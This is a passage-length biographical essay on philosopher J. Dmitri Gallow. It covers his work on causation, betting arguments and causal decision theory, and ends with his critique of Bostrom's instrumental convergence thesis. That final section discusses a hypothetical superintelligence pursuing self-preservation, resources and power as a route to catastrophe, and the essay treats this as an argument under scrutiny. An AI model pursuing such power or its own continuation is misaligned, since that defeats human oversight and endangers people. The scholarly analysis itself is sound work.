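# J. Dmitri Gallow: a decision theorist's career and route to writing on AI risk

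## Training at Michigan and early work on causation and belief, 2014 to 2020

J. Dmitri Gallow, a philosopher and Associate Professor at the University of Southern California, works on causation, chance, belief and rational choice. Most of Gallow's papers address technical questions in academic philosophy, such as what it takes for one event to cause another or how new evidence should change a person's beliefs. In 2023 Gallow held a fellowship at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI, and wrote a paper testing the claim that almost any superintelligent machine would seek survival, resources and power.

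PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers, dates Gallow's Michigan doctorate to 2014. MINT, a research group that lists Gallow as an affiliate, gives the order of the posts that followed, but the dates of the early ones have to be inferred from other sources. The University of Michigan's *Michigan Philosophy News* (2014) reports that Gallow had accepted a postdoctoral fellowship at New York University. The preprint of Gallow's *The Emergence of Causation*, which the *Journal of Philosophy* published in 2015, gives a Pittsburgh email address, as does Gallow's *Causation, Production, and Dependence*, a draft from October 2018. These addresses suggest that Gallow held a post at Pittsburgh from about 2015 until at least late 2018. None of these sources gives Gallow's rank at Pittsburgh or the date the New York fellowship ended.

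| When | Where | Post |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | University of Michigan | PhD in philosophy |
| From 2014 | New York University | Postdoctoral fellow (end date not found) |
| About 2015 to at least October 2018 | University of Pittsburgh | Rank and exact dates not found |
| Early 2020s | Dianoia Institute of Philosophy, Australian Catholic University | Research institute post |
| 2023 | Center for AI Safety | Visiting fellow |
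| Now | University of Southern California | Associate Professor |

James Joyce supervised Gallow's dissertation, also titled *The Emergence of Causation*. Joyce wrote one of the standard books on causal decision theory, and Allan Gibbard, also at Michigan, had helped found the theory in the 1970s. So Gallow trained in a department where philosophers studied causation and choice together.

### Credence, expected utility and the Newcomb problem

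Decision theorists start from credence, a degree of belief expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. They then rank acts by expected utility, the average value of an act's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities if you do the act. How you interpret "if you do the act" usually makes no difference. The Newcomb problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, is the standard case where it does.

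You face two boxes. The open one holds 1,000 dollars. A predictor with an excellent record has already put 1,000,000 dollars in the closed one if it expected you to take the closed box alone, and nothing if it expected you to take both. Your payoffs, in dollars, are:

| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both |
|---|---|---|
| You take the closed box only | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| You take both boxes | 1,001,000 | 1,000 |

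Suppose the predictor gets 99 people in 100 right, whichever way they choose. Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that you should choose the act you would be most glad to learn you had chosen. It weights each outcome O by your credence in O conditional on the act A:

V(A) = Σ C(O | A) × u(O)

Taking one box then scores 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000, while taking both scores 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000, so EDT favours taking one box.

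Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that you should choose the act you expect to bring about the best results. Nothing you do now can reach back and fill the box. So CDT uses your credences about the states K that lie outside your control, and leaves those credences alone as it moves from one act to the other:

U(A) = Σ C(K) × u(A and K)

If p is your credence that the million is there, taking one box scores 1,000,000 × p and taking both scores 1,000,000 × p + 1,000, so taking both scores higher whatever p is.

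One-boxers point out that they end up richer. Defenders of CDT reply that the predictor set out the money before anyone chose, and that each one-boxer gave up an extra 1,000 dollars. They think EDT confuses evidence of a good outcome with causing one. Staying away from the doctor is evidence that you're healthy, since healthy people tend to stay away, but it doesn't make you healthy.

Gallow later proposed a revision of CDT. His earlier work on causation bears on it because CDT tells you to weigh what your act would bring about, so unsettled questions about causation are also unsettled questions for CDT. *Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking* (Gallow, 2022) gives an example. Suppose the laws of nature are deterministic. It seems true both that a different choice by you would not have broken those laws and that it would not have changed the initial conditions of the universe.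 Standard theories of "what would have happened if" have to reject at least one of these claims, and rejecting either causes problems for CDT.

### Large events and the particles that make them up

In the 2015 paper, Gallow asks whether causation between large events, such as Zimbabwe's monetary policy causing its hyperinflation, comes down to causation between the particle movements that make up those events. He sorts the possible answers into three camps. Causal reductionists hold that a large event C caused a large event E exactly when the particle-level event that makes up C caused the particle-level event that makes up E. Causal eliminativists hold that particle-level causation is the only causation there is. Causal emergentists, including Gallow, accept that large events cause one another but deny that these causal relations always match the particle-level ones.

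The argument turns on a planet. Gliese 163c is about 49 light years away, and Gallow considers a single trip around its star, starting in 1900. Three claims about it can't all be true:

- A large event caused another if the particle-level event behind the one caused the particle-level event behind the other.
- The orbit of Gliese 163c did not cause stagflation on Earth.
- The particle-level event behind the orbit did cause the particle-level event behind stagflation.

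Gallow first defends the claim about the particles, because it sounds like the one to reject. A particle-level event, as Gallow defines it, includes the exact mass, charge and path of every particle involved. Such events are extremely fragile. If one particle in the planet had moved slightly differently, its gravitational pull on every particle on Earth would have differed slightly, and the precise event behind stagflation would not have happened. That event therefore depends on how the planet's particles moved, and almost everyone who analyses causation through counterfactuals accepts that such dependence is enough for causation. Gallow argues that rival theories give the same result. On theories that trace physical processes, for instance, photons bounce off the planet, exchange momentum with it, and some of them end up striking particles on Earth.

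If the claim about the particles stands, a reductionist has to say that the orbit caused stagflation and then explain why that sounds absurd. Gallow spends the rest of the paper on such explanations. David Lewis, whose theories of causation set the terms of the modern debate, had suggested that we ignore causes with negligible influence. In Gallow's counterexample, Sabeen is about to slip a fatal poison into Stephanie's drink. You can't stop it, so you add an anaesthetic, and Stephanie dies quietly instead of in agony. Your anaesthetic made an enormous difference to how she died. Given the anaesthetic, the poison made rather little difference. Yet everyone says the poison caused the death and the anaesthetic didn't, so size of influence can't determine what we call a cause.

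Another rescue treats "C caused E" as a way of saying that C helps to explain E. Gallow objects with an example from an old joke about sleeping potions. If you already know that a herb put you to sleep, being told that it has a "dormitive virtue" (a power to cause sleep) explains nothing. Yet the herb's dormitive virtue still seems to have caused your sleepiness.

This is an argument by elimination, so its strength depends on how complete its list of alternatives is. Gallow concedes that a reductionist can always come up with another explanation of how we talk. But the conclusion is weaker than its name suggests. Emergentism in this sense is compatible with physics fixing every fact, including the causal facts. The view is only that the causal facts about particles don't by themselves settle the causal facts about policies and prices. Lewis's 1973 theory already has that consequence.

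### A theory of causation that survives a change of model

Gallow's next papers were on structural causal models, which now dominate the subject, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation*. Such a model has a variable for each feature of a situation you want to track. Some variables are simply given values, and the rest have equations that determine their values from those of other variables. The equations run in only one direction, so rain determines whether the umbrella is up, but the umbrella doesn't determine whether it rains. To find out what would have happened if a variable had been different, you replace its equation with a value you choose and solve the remaining equations. In *A theory of structural determination* (2016), Gallow asked what makes such a model correct, and argued against the usual answer, that certain counterfactuals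 have to be true.

The main result appeared in *A Model-Invariant Theory of Causation*, which the *Philosophical Review* published in 2021. According to its abstract on PhilArchive, the theory's verdicts do not change when you remove an inessential variable from a model. The 2018 draft, which has nearly the same abstract, explains why this property is desirable.

Take the draft's case of a tax cut that needs one more vote. Sammy votes for it, and it passes. Tammy would have voted for it had Sammy not done so, but is now free to vote against and please the constituents. Sammy's vote caused the bill to pass, and Tammy's readiness didn't. In a model with one extra step for the counting of votes, let S stand for Sammy's voting yes, V for that vote entering the tally, R for Tammy's readiness, T for Tammy's voting yes, and P for the bill's passing, with 1 for yes and 0 for no:

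V := S

T := R and not S

P := T or V

Both S and R are 1, so V is 1, T is 0 and P is 1. If S were 0, Tammy would step in, making T 1, and the bill would still pass. P therefore does not depend on S, so the simplest counterfactual theory wrongly implies that Sammy is not a cause. The usual repair is to hold T at its actual value of 0 while changing S. The bill then fails, so Sammy counts as a cause.

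Gallow objects that the repair needs T to be in the model. If you take Tammy's readiness for granted and drop R, the equation for T becomes "not S". T then only links S to P, so you can drop it as well, and P's equation becomes "not S, or V". This smaller model is less complete but still correct. Yet without T to hold fixed, the usual repair no longer counts Sammy as a cause, even though the vote itself hasn't changed.

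Gallow's own solution is to check one equation at a time. In the draft's terms, P depends locally on V if changing V would change P while the other inputs to P's equation keep their actual values. It would in both models, because the other input is 0 in each. In the full model that input is T, and in the small model it is "not S", which is 0 because S is 1. V also depends locally on S, so both models contain a chain from Sammy to the bill. There is no such chain from Tammy's readiness, because with S at 1 a change in R makes no difference to T.

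A chain of dependence isn't always enough for causation, though. Suppose a dog bites Michael's right hand, so he hails a taxi with his left, and the taxi stops. The stopping depends on the hailing, and the hailing depends on the bite, but the bite didn't cause the taxi to stop. According to Gallow, this is because the two links involve different contrasts. The bite explains why Michael used his left hand *rather than his right*, while the taxi stopped because he used his left hand *rather than not hailing at all*.

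In a harder case, a boulder comes loose above a hiker, who sees it and jumps clear. Let S be the boulder coming loose, V the jump, R the absence of any other boulder, T the path staying clear, and P the hiker's survival. The equations and values are the same as in the tax vote, but the boulder did not cause the hiker to survive. Because no theory based only on equations and values can distinguish the two cases, Gallow follows several earlier writers and also labels each value as default (how things stay if nothing interferes) or deviant.

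Andreas and Günther, in *The Epochetic Analysis of Causation Compared to Counterfactual Accounts*, set out how the published theory puts these parts together. A network of paths from cause to effect counts as causal if you can assign each variable in it a contrast value such that:

1. the effect's contrast differs from its actual value;
2. every later variable has its actual value, rather than its contrast, because its parents in the network have theirs, rather than their contrasts;
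3. wherever a side path leaves the network or rejoins it, the variable at that point has a value more deviant than its contrast.

The cause and the effect must also be more deviant than their contrasts, and the network must contain no smaller network that would suffice. In the vote, the side path through Tammy leaves at S and rejoins at P, and both a yes vote and a passed bill are deviant. In the boulder case, the side path rejoins at the hiker's survival, which is the default, so the theory correctly implies that there is no causation.

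Andreas and Günther, who defend a rival theory, call Gallow's theory perhaps the most elaborate account of its kind, but they object to its labels. In their example, Paula normally drives through a tunnel to cross a mountain range. The tunnel is closed, so she crosses by the mountain pass instead. The closure caused the detour but surely not the crossing, yet Gallow's theory counts it as a cause of both. The objection applies just where model invariance is most demanding. Once you take Tammy's readiness for granted, the vote and the tunnel have the same equations, so only the labels can distinguish them. Gallow's answer to switches in general is that they don't transmit deviancy. That is plausible for a railway switch with two equally normal positions, but much less so for a closed tunnel.

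Prevention is also a problem for the theory, because preventing something often results in a default state, which the official version says can't be an effect. The 2021 paper offers a variant that doesn't require causes and effects to be deviant. Andreas and Günther reply that every omission and every ordinary position of a switch then becomes a potential cause. McDonald, in *Essential Structure for Causal Models*, objects to the labels "default" and "deviant" altogether, arguing that they bring a normative element into what should be a plain fact about the world. Gallow kept the labels but made them less restrictive. *How to trace a causal process* (Gallow 2023) lets you trace either the deviant consequences of an event or all its potential consequences, and counts anything along either kind of process as an effect.

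### Betting arguments about belief

PhilPeople lists conditionalization and Dutch books among Gallow's specialisms, and the two meet in *Diachronic Dutch Books and Evidential Import*, which Gallow published in 2019. Conditionalization is the standard rule for learning. When you learn E, your new credence in a hypothesis H should equal your old credence in H given E:

C_new(H) = C(H and E) / C(E)

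Lewis gave a well-known argument for the rule. If you plan to respond to evidence in any other way, a bookmaker can offer you a series of bets, called a Dutch book, that each look fair to you at the time but together lose you money whatever happens. A bookmaker can't do this to people who conditionalize.

Gallow argues that this theorem assumes the possible pieces of evidence you might learn exclude one another. Without that assumption, some people who break the rule are safe from a certain loss, while people who follow it can face one.

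A small example (not Gallow's own) shows how. You are dozing on a night train, and your credence in rain is 1/2. If it rains, there is an even chance that you will hear it. If you hear nothing, you won't notice that you heard nothing. So you will learn either that it is raining or nothing, and learning nothing doesn't exclude rain, since it can rain without your hearing it. If you learn nothing, conditionalization leaves your credence in rain at 1/2. But your credence in rain *given that you won't hear any* is only 1/3, because you are twice as likely to hear nothing if it is dry as if it is raining.

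The bookmaker exploits the gap. Before you fall asleep, you sell the bookmaker, for 4 dollars, a ticket that pays 12 dollars if it rains. The sale is void if you hear rain. You also buy, for 3 dollars, a ticket that pays 4 dollars if you don't hear rain. Both prices are fair given your credences. Later, if you haven't heard rain, you buy a ticket that pays 12 dollars if it rains, for 6 dollars, which is fair at a credence of 1/2. The two rain tickets then cancel out at a loss of 2 dollars and the other ticket earns you 1 dollar, so you lose 1 dollar overall. If you did hear rain, you lose the 3 dollars you paid for the second ticket.

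You could have avoided this by dropping to 1/3 in the silence. But then your response would depend not only on your old credences and the evidence you received, but also on what you might have learned and didn't. Gallow concludes that the popular idea that a sure loss is a mark of irrationality conflicts with another, that rational belief depends only on prior belief and acquired evidence. The betting argument for conditionalization needs both ideas, so Gallow holds that the argument is invalid.

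The natural objection to the train case is that a rational person who hears nothing can surely notice this, so "I heard no rain" becomes part of the evidence. The possible pieces of evidence then exclude one another again, conditionalizing gives 1/3, and the bookmaker makes nothing. A critic can add that this bookmaker knows when you have heard nothing and you don't, and that losing money to someone better informed isn't irrational.

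The complaint about noticing assumes that your evidence always tells you what your evidence is. Externalists in epistemology deny that, and Gallow took up their side of the question in *Updating for Externalists* (2021). If they are right, conditionalization conflicts with another standard principle, reflection, which says that your credence today should match the credence you expect to have tomorrow. In the train case, for example, your credence in rain is 1/2, but if you plan to conditionalize, the average credence you expect to end up with is 5/8. Gallow advises externalists to keep reflection and give up conditionalization. He offers them a replacement rule, which you will follow if the way you respond to evidence maximises the expected accuracy of your beliefs.

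## Causal decision theory and the move to Australian Catholic University, 2020 to 2022

Gallow's move from Pittsburgh to Melbourne became public in January 2020. The philosophy news blog Leiter Reports announced in *Three more senior appointments for the Australian Catholic University in Melbourne* that he would join the university's Dianoia Institute of Philosophy as a Senior Research Fellow, a rank equivalent to associate professor.

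The institute was nine months old. The university had announced it in April 2019 as a research institute, under the plainer name Institute for Philosophy. According to ACU (2019), the vice-chancellor, Greg Craven, wanted to make philosophy one of the university's strongest research areas. The director was Stephen Finlay, who works on metaethics (what moral claims mean and what could make them true). Finlay came from the University of Southern California, where Gallow now works, and kept an affiliation there.

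The university recruited senior academics. Besides Gallow, Leiter Reports named two new full professors, Clayton Littlejohn from King's College London and Gillian Russell from the University of North Carolina. Two honorary professors would spend about a month a year in residence. Neither announcement gives salaries or contract lengths. The university moved to close the institute in 2023.

Gallow published his revision of causal decision theory in the year of his appointment, but he had worked on it at Pittsburgh. In the acknowledgements he thanks James Joyce, his former supervisor, and a discussion group that met at Pittsburgh in the summer of 2019.

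### Good news about the world and good news about the act

Causal decision theorists call EDT's preference for acts that are merely good signs "managing the news". They avoid this by ignoring any evidence your act would give you about matters outside your control. In *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News* (2020), Gallow argues that they ignore too much. An act can be evidence that the world is already good, which is no reason to do it. But it can also be evidence that the act itself will do a lot of good, and Gallow thinks this evidence should count.

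His test case is Death in Damascus, which Allan Gibbard and William Harper introduced in 1978. You must go to Aleppo or Damascus. Death has predicted your choice and is waiting in the city he predicted. In Gallow's version, Death leans towards guessing Damascus. The probability that you meet him is 90 per cent if you go to Damascus and 60 per cent if you go to Aleppo. Living is worth 10 to you and dying is worth 0.

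Under EDT, Aleppo scores 4 and Damascus 1, because you have a 40 per cent chance of surviving given that you go to Aleppo and a 10 per cent chance given that you go to Damascus.

Orthodox CDT has more trouble. It needs your credence about where Death is now, and that depends on where you think you will go. If a is your credence that you will go to Aleppo, your credence that Death is in Damascus is 0.4a + 0.9(1 − a), and the scores are:

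U(Aleppo) = 9 − 5a

U(Damascus) = 1 + 5a

CDT favours Aleppo when a is below 4/5 and Damascus when a is above 4/5. Suppose you start out undecided and set off for Aleppo because CDT favours it. Once you are confident of going there, CDT favours Damascus. If you then turn round, it favours Aleppo again.

Gallow's main objection is that you could see this coming. You knew from the start that choosing Aleppo would be evidence that Death was there, so a theory that includes this evidence only after you have chosen leaves out information you already had. Some causal theorists, including Joyce, let you deliberate until you stop wavering. At a credence of exactly 4/5 for Aleppo, the two cities score the same, and you may perhaps pick either. This ends the loop, but it ranks the cities equally even though choosing one is a much worse sign for your survival.

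Gallow instead compares acts in pairs. For any two acts A and B:

I_A(A, B) = Σ C(K | A) × [u(A and K) − u(B and K)]

N(A, B) = I_A(A, B) − I_B(B, A)

Here K is a state of the world outside your control, such as Death being in Aleppo, and C(K | A) is your credence in K given that you do A. u(A and K) is the value to you of doing A when K holds, so the bracket is the amount by which A beats B in that state. I_A(A, B) is how much better than B you would expect A to do once you learned that you had chosen A, and I_B(B, A) is the matching figure for B. If N(A, B) is positive, you have reason to prefer A.

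For Aleppo the improvement is 0.6 × (0 − 10) + 0.4 × (10 − 0) = −2. For Damascus it is 0.9 × (0 − 10) + 0.1 × (10 − 0) = −8. Both are bad news, since whichever city you pick, you would probably have done better in the other, but −2 is less bad than −8. N(Aleppo, Damascus) is 6, so you should go to Aleppo regardless of which city you expected to choose.

In the Newcomb problem, the formula agrees with orthodox CDT. The improvement is 1,000 for taking both boxes and −1,000 for taking one, however accurate the predictor is.

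All three theories give different recommendations after a small change to Death in Damascus, though the change is not Gallow's own. Suppose that if Death predicted Damascus, he also spared your sister, whose life is worth as much to you as your own. She is already safe or already doomed, and your trip can't alter that. On EDT, Damascus now scores 10, with 9 from the good news about her and 1 from your own slim chance of survival. Aleppo scores 8, so EDT recommends Damascus, even though you will probably die there. Orthodox CDT's recommendation is as unstable as before, because her life adds the same amount to both scores. In Gallow's formula, her life cancels out in the subtraction, and Aleppo still comes out ahead by 6.

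| Case | EDT | Orthodox CDT | Gallow's revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb problem | Closed box only | Both boxes | Both boxes |
| Death in Damascus | Aleppo | Depends on what you expect to do | Aleppo |
| Death in Damascus, with the sister | Damascus | Depends on what you expect to do | Aleppo |

### Three or more acts, and an objection

The philosopher David James Barnett agrees with Gallow about choices between two acts, and thinks that these pairwise comparisons also settle choices among three or more. But the comparisons can form a cycle. In one of Gallow's examples, you may take one of three boxes, P, Q or R, and a predictor is right 80 per cent of the time. If she expected you to take P, she put 50 dollars in R. If she expected R, she put 100 dollars in Q, and if she expected Q, she put 150 dollars in P. The formula gives a reason of strength 115 to prefer P to Q, one of 80 to prefer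 Q to R, and one of 15 to prefer R to P.

Barnett accepts the circle, but Gallow thinks circular preferences are irrational. He lists the reasons from strongest to weakest and strikes out any that would complete a circle with those above it. Here he strikes out the reason of strength 15, which leaves P first, Q second and R third. Gallow adapted the procedure from a voting rule by Nicolaus Tideman.

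One advantage of Gallow's ranking is that it doesn't depend on how finely you divide up your options. In a variant of the case, a fairy godmother replaces Death and has left a cake in the city she predicted, with the same odds as before, and you start out thinking you are equally likely to take each route. With one road to each city, orthodox CDT favours Damascus. If there are four more equally good roads to Aleppo, your initial credence that you will end up there is 5/6, which is enough to make CDT favour Aleppo, while Gallow's ranking still puts Damascus first.

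The revision also has a consequence that many causal theorists will dislike. They usually accept a principle of dominance, which says that you should prefer one act to another if it does better whatever the world is like. This is the simplest argument for taking both boxes in the Newcomb problem. Gallow's theory violates the principle in a case that Jack Spencer and Ian Wells devised as a counterexample to it. You point at a black box or a white one and get what is inside. A predictor has put 100 dollars in whichever box she expected you not to point at. She is always right about you if you point with your left hand, but no better than a coin toss if you point with your right, and using your right hand costs 1 dollar. Wherever the money is, pointing with your left hand leaves you a dollar better off than pointing at the same box with your right. Yet people who point with their left hand get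 nothing, while those who point with their right average 49 dollars.

Gallow's formula gives reasons of strength 98 to prefer right-handed black to left-handed white and right-handed white to left-handed black. The reasons to prefer left to right on the same box have a strength of 2 each. These four preferences form a cycle, so one of the weak reasons must be dropped. Because the two are tied, Gallow tries dropping each in turn. A different right-handed option ranks first each time, and he concludes that both are permissible.

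One objection is that dominance always gives you a reason, but one that stronger reasons can override. Gallow replies that "everyone's sin is no one's sin": in this case something counts against every option, because anyone who points with the left hand is certain that the other box has the money.

A defender of dominance needn't accept that. No other option beats left-handed pointing in every state, and being certain after you choose that you chose badly is a different fault from choosing a dominated option. The idea that right-handed pointers must be doing something right because they end up richer is also uncomfortably close to the one-boxer's argument, which causal theorists reject. Gallow can at least reply that the Newcomb problem has only two acts, so there is no circle and nothing to override dominance.

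### Knowing the outcome in advance

By 2022 Gallow was publishing from the Dianoia Institute. In *Decision and Foreknowledge* (2022), he defended CDT against a different worry, that it has no obvious way to handle knowledge of facts your act can affect. Foreknowledge in Gallow's sense is knowledge about the future that the future events themselves cause. You would have it if an oracle, perhaps a time traveller, had seen how things turn out and told you. David Lewis thought decisions made with such knowledge "much more problematic for decision theory than the Newcomb problems".

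Gallow argues that foreknowledge raises no new problem for causal decision theory (CDT). He thinks some of the supposed problems are not real, and others are problems for theories of what would have happened if you had acted differently. The rest, he argues, are real problems that CDT already had.

His main example of a false alarm involves a sticker. There is a Christmas gift for you and another for your sister. One contains this year's hottest toy and the other a lump of coal. You can put a sticker on either gift, and the oracle tells you that the one you put it on contains the toy. It is tempting to put the sticker on your own gift, and a decision theory proposed by Christopher Hitchcock recommends doing so. On Hitchcock's theory, you first suppose that the sticker is on your gift, then add what the oracle told you, that the gift with the sticker contains the toy, and conclude that the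 toy is yours.

Under CDT, you take the steps in the opposite order. You start with what the oracle told you, which leaves two possibilities: you have the toy and will put the sticker on your own gift, or you have the coal and will put it on your sister's. Moving the sticker wouldn't change who has the toy, so CDT rates the two acts equally. Gallow supports this with a case in which your sister has to pay 90 dollars to put the sticker on her own gift, and you can see inside both gifts. Whatever you see, you know she is wasting 90 dollars.

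A bet on a coin seems to be a bigger problem for CDT. The bet costs 50 dollars and pays 150 if a fair coin lands heads, so you would gain 100 or lose 50. The oracle tells you that the coin will land tails. If the probability that you would win if you bet is the coin's chance of landing heads, then betting has an expected value of 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 50 = 25 dollars, and CDT favours a bet you know you will lose.

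Gallow traces the problem to how "were you to bet" is read. Suppose you turn down a bet on heads and the coin lands heads. The chance of heads was only a half, but you would certainly have won had you bet, because betting doesn't affect the coin. Gallow therefore argues that when you suppose a different choice, you should hold fixed whatever doesn't causally depend on it. The bet then scores −50 and CDT rejects it. But Lewis's version of CDT lacks this constraint, so Gallow's defence doesn't extend to it.

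Instability is an old problem for causal decision theory. In one example, you are a pauper about to go into battle. Armour would cost your life savings and raise your chance of survival from 10 to 90 per cent. An oracle tells you that you will survive. Gallow assigns a value of 11 to living with your savings, 10 to living without them, 1 to dying with them and 0 to dying without them.

If you are going to buy the armour, buying is worth 10 and not buying would have been worth 0.1 × 11 + 0.9 × 1 = 2. If you are not going to buy it, not buying is worth 11 and buying would have been worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. So CDT favours buying if your credence that you will buy is above 1/5, and not buying if it is below. This is the same problem as with the godmother's cake. Applied here, the 2020 formula favours buying, because buying improves on the alternative by 10 − 2 = 8, while not buying improves on it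 by 11 − 9 = 2. EDT favours not buying, by 11 to 10.

The oracle told you that you will survive, but not that you would survive whatever you did. Gallow therefore thinks it is a mistake to say that you will survive "anyway", as many people will when they side with EDT here.

Reuben Stern's theory holds your foreknowledge fixed while you compare your options, and Gallow's objection to it is the most persuasive argument in the paper. In his example, you can take 1 dollar or 100, and an oracle tells you that in ten minutes you will be 100 dollars richer. If you hold that fixed and suppose you take the 1 dollar, you still end up 100 dollars richer, so the two options score the same. Gallow concludes that when your knowledge depends on what you are going to choose, you can't always take it for granted while choosing.

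### The dispute with Brian Hedden

Brian Hedden, then at the Australian National University, challenged CDT on other grounds. He set out his view in a talk that the Oxford Epistemology Group (2022) hosted in June 2022, and then in *Counterfactual Decision Theory* (2023), published in *Mind*. Hedden argues that you should judge an act by what would be likely to happen if you did it, and that this theory differs from CDT and is better. Gallow replied in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, which PhilPeople dates to 2024.

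Much of the reply is historical. Robert Stalnaker, and then Gibbard and Harper, gave CDT its earliest formula:

U(A) = Σ C(if you did A, O would result) × u(O)

Hedden prefers this formula too. Gallow shows that the later versions by Lewis, Skyrms, Sobel and Joyce agree with it under certain assumptions. Hedden wrote of Joyce's version that "my only objection is terminological".

One real difference remains. Sometimes there may be no fact about which outcome would have followed, and Hedden thinks that in such cases there is no fact about its chance either, whereas Lewis's theory needs those chances. But Joyce, himself a causal decision theorist, had already raised the same doubt. He asked what the chance would be of your extra child becoming a dentist if you had one more child than you ever will.

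Hedden also offers three kinds of case in which causing an outcome is not the same as making a difference to it. In the first, you want a window broken and someone else's rock is already flying towards it. If you throw yours, it will knock the other aside and break the window, but throwing takes some effort. Your throw would cause a good result, yet it would be pointless. Hedden grants that every existing version of CDT favours not throwing, but says that this departs from CDT's guiding idea, that you should do what is likely to cause good results. Gallow answers that the guiding idea was always about what you can influence, and that you have no influence over whether this window breaks. He admits that CDT's founders sometimes put the idea carelessly, and that the usual slogan, that you should choose the act you expect to bring about the best results, is not strictly right.

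The second case concerns acts you value for themselves. You would enjoy a walk before dinner, but the walk doesn't *cause* itself, so Hedden suggests that CDT leaves its value out. This objection is the weakest of the three, because Lewis's formula assigns a value to each combination of act and state, so it already counts the value of the walk.

The third case is about determinism. Bet A costs 10 dollars and bet B costs 1. Each pays 11 dollars if Q is true, where Q is the proposition that the laws of nature and the initial state of the universe together entail that you take bet A. You are almost certain that the laws are deterministic, so you expect to gain 1 dollar if you take A and lose 1 dollar if you take B. Hedden argues that CDT must still favour B. Q is about the laws and the distant past, which you can't affect, and B leaves you 9 dollars better off than A whether or not Q is true.

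Gallow replies that B can't do better than A when Q is true, because if Q is true you don't take B. Lewis required the states in his formula to be compatible with every act open to you, and Q isn't.

That answers the dominance argument, but it doesn't guarantee that CDT favours A. Lewis thought that if you had chosen differently, there would have been a tiny breach of the actual laws just before your choice. On this view, if p is your credence that you will take A, then A scores 11p − 10 and B scores −1, so CDT favours A only if p is above 9/11. Once again CDT favours whichever act you are confident you will choose. Hedden's formula has no advantage here, because it gives the same scores if you accept Lewis's account of what would have happened.

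## The 2023 AI safety fellowship and the paper on instrumental convergence

From January to August 2023, the Center for AI Safety ran a fellowship for philosophers in San Francisco. Gallow, still a Senior Research Fellow at the Dianoia Institute, was one of about a dozen who took part. The Center wanted philosophers because, according to its *About Us* page, the concepts of AI safety were still "nebulous, imprecise, and ill-defined", and philosophers are good at clarifying such things.

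The Center for AI Safety advertised the fellowship in *Research Fellow* (2022) as running from 9 January to 4 August. Each fellow would get a $60,000 grant and another $20,000 for housing. Doctoral students and professors could apply without experience in AI. The suggested topics included possible flaws in the existing arguments that AI poses an existential risk, so a paper attacking one of those arguments fit the programme. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker, recommended $1,433,000 for the fellowship, a workshop and some competition prizes. Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety — Philosophy Fellowship and NeurIPS Prizes* (2023) dates the award to February 2023, a month after the advertised start.

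The Center for AI Safety's *CAIS Philosophy Fellowship 2023* lists thirteen guest speakers, including the ethicist Peter Railton, from Gallow's old department at Michigan, and the decision theorist Lara Buchak. Rohin Shah of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, who had co-written one of the mathematical papers on power-seeking that Gallow cites, also spoke. Among the other fellows, Elliott Thornley worked on corrigibility (how to build AI systems that accept correction), and Cameron Kirk-Giannini worked on the wellbeing of AI systems. The Center for AI Safety (2023) reported that the fellows had produced 21 papers by the end of the year.

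According to his profile on the Center for AI Safety website, Gallow was using decision theory to investigate the thesis of instrumental convergence. He does not appear to have published any account of why he applied to the fellowship.

On 14 June 2023 he posted a draft, *Instrumental Convergence?*, on the Alignment Forum, where researchers discuss AI safety. It was part of a series of drafts on which the fellows wanted comments. He also presented the material at the Dianoia Institute, Hong Kong University, St. Norbert's College and EAGxMelbourne, an effective altruism conference. The final paper has a bolder title, *Instrumental Divergence*, but its argument and most of its wording match the draft. The paper doesn't address the two objections that readers of the draft pressed hardest, one about whole families of plans and the other about the independence of Sia's desires.

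### Useful to have, rational to seek

Gallow challenges an argument from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). Its first premise, the orthogonality thesis, is that any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a superintelligent machine might want nothing but paperclips. Its second, the instrumental convergence thesis, is that agents with very different final goals are likely to pursue the same means. Bostrom lists self-preservation, keeping one's goals, cognitive enhancement, better technology and more resources. Together, the premises suggest that a superintelligent machine probably wouldn't share our values and would probably want our resources. Bostrom infers, with some hedging, that existential catastrophe is the "default outcome" of creating a superintelligence.

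Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, imagines a superintelligent and instrumentally rational agent called Sia, whose desires are unknown. He then splits the convergence thesis into two claims:

- It would probably be useful to Sia to *have* power, technology, resources and so on.
- It would probably be rational for Sia to *pursue* them.

Predicting Sia's behaviour requires a claim about what Sia will pursue, and Gallow denies that this follows from a claim about what would be useful to Sia. A billion dollars would help him achieve his ends, but he isn't trying to become a billionaire, because trying would take too much time and probably fail. Whether to pursue something depends on the time and resources required, the risks and the alternatives, as well as the benefit.

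The claim that power is useful can also be trivial. It is trivial if "power" means the ability to get what you want with no downside, because anything that might help and has no downside is useful. If "power" means having more options, the claim is not trivial but may be false, since more options take longer to consider and other people may resent you for having them.

Some people had told Gallow that a superintelligence could acquire power at little cost. He answers that a cost is something you don't want, so anyone who calls Sia's costs low is already assuming something about Sia's desires. This reply is slightly too quick, because how much time and material a project uses also depends on ability. An agent that can do in a minute what takes us a decade gives up less time that it wanted for other things. But Gallow's case doesn't depend on this reply, because he goes on to test directly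 the claim that Sia would pursue power.

### Drawing desires at random

For the sake of argument, Gallow grants Bostrom that Sia has desires, although much existing technology does its job without any. He also grants that, unless someone designs Sia's desires carefully, we should treat them as a random draw from all possible desires. He notes that this second concession is generous, since a system trained for a task may well be more likely to want to do that task than to want something arbitrary.

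To make the draw precise, he represents Sia's desires as a function D that gives each possible world W a number, which is higher the better W satisfies Sia. A "world" here is a complete history of everything. He assumes that there are finitely many worlds and puts these conditions on the draw:

- Your expectation of D(W) is the same for every world. Call it μ.
- D(W) is as likely to exceed μ by any given amount as to fall short of it by that amount.
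- Learning how much Sia values some worlds tells you nothing about how much it values others.
- The possible values form a continuous range, so that exact ties have probability zero.

One reader of the draft doubted that any probability distribution could meet such conditions if the number of worlds were unbounded. With finitely many worlds, independent normal distributions (bell curves) with the same mean meet them.

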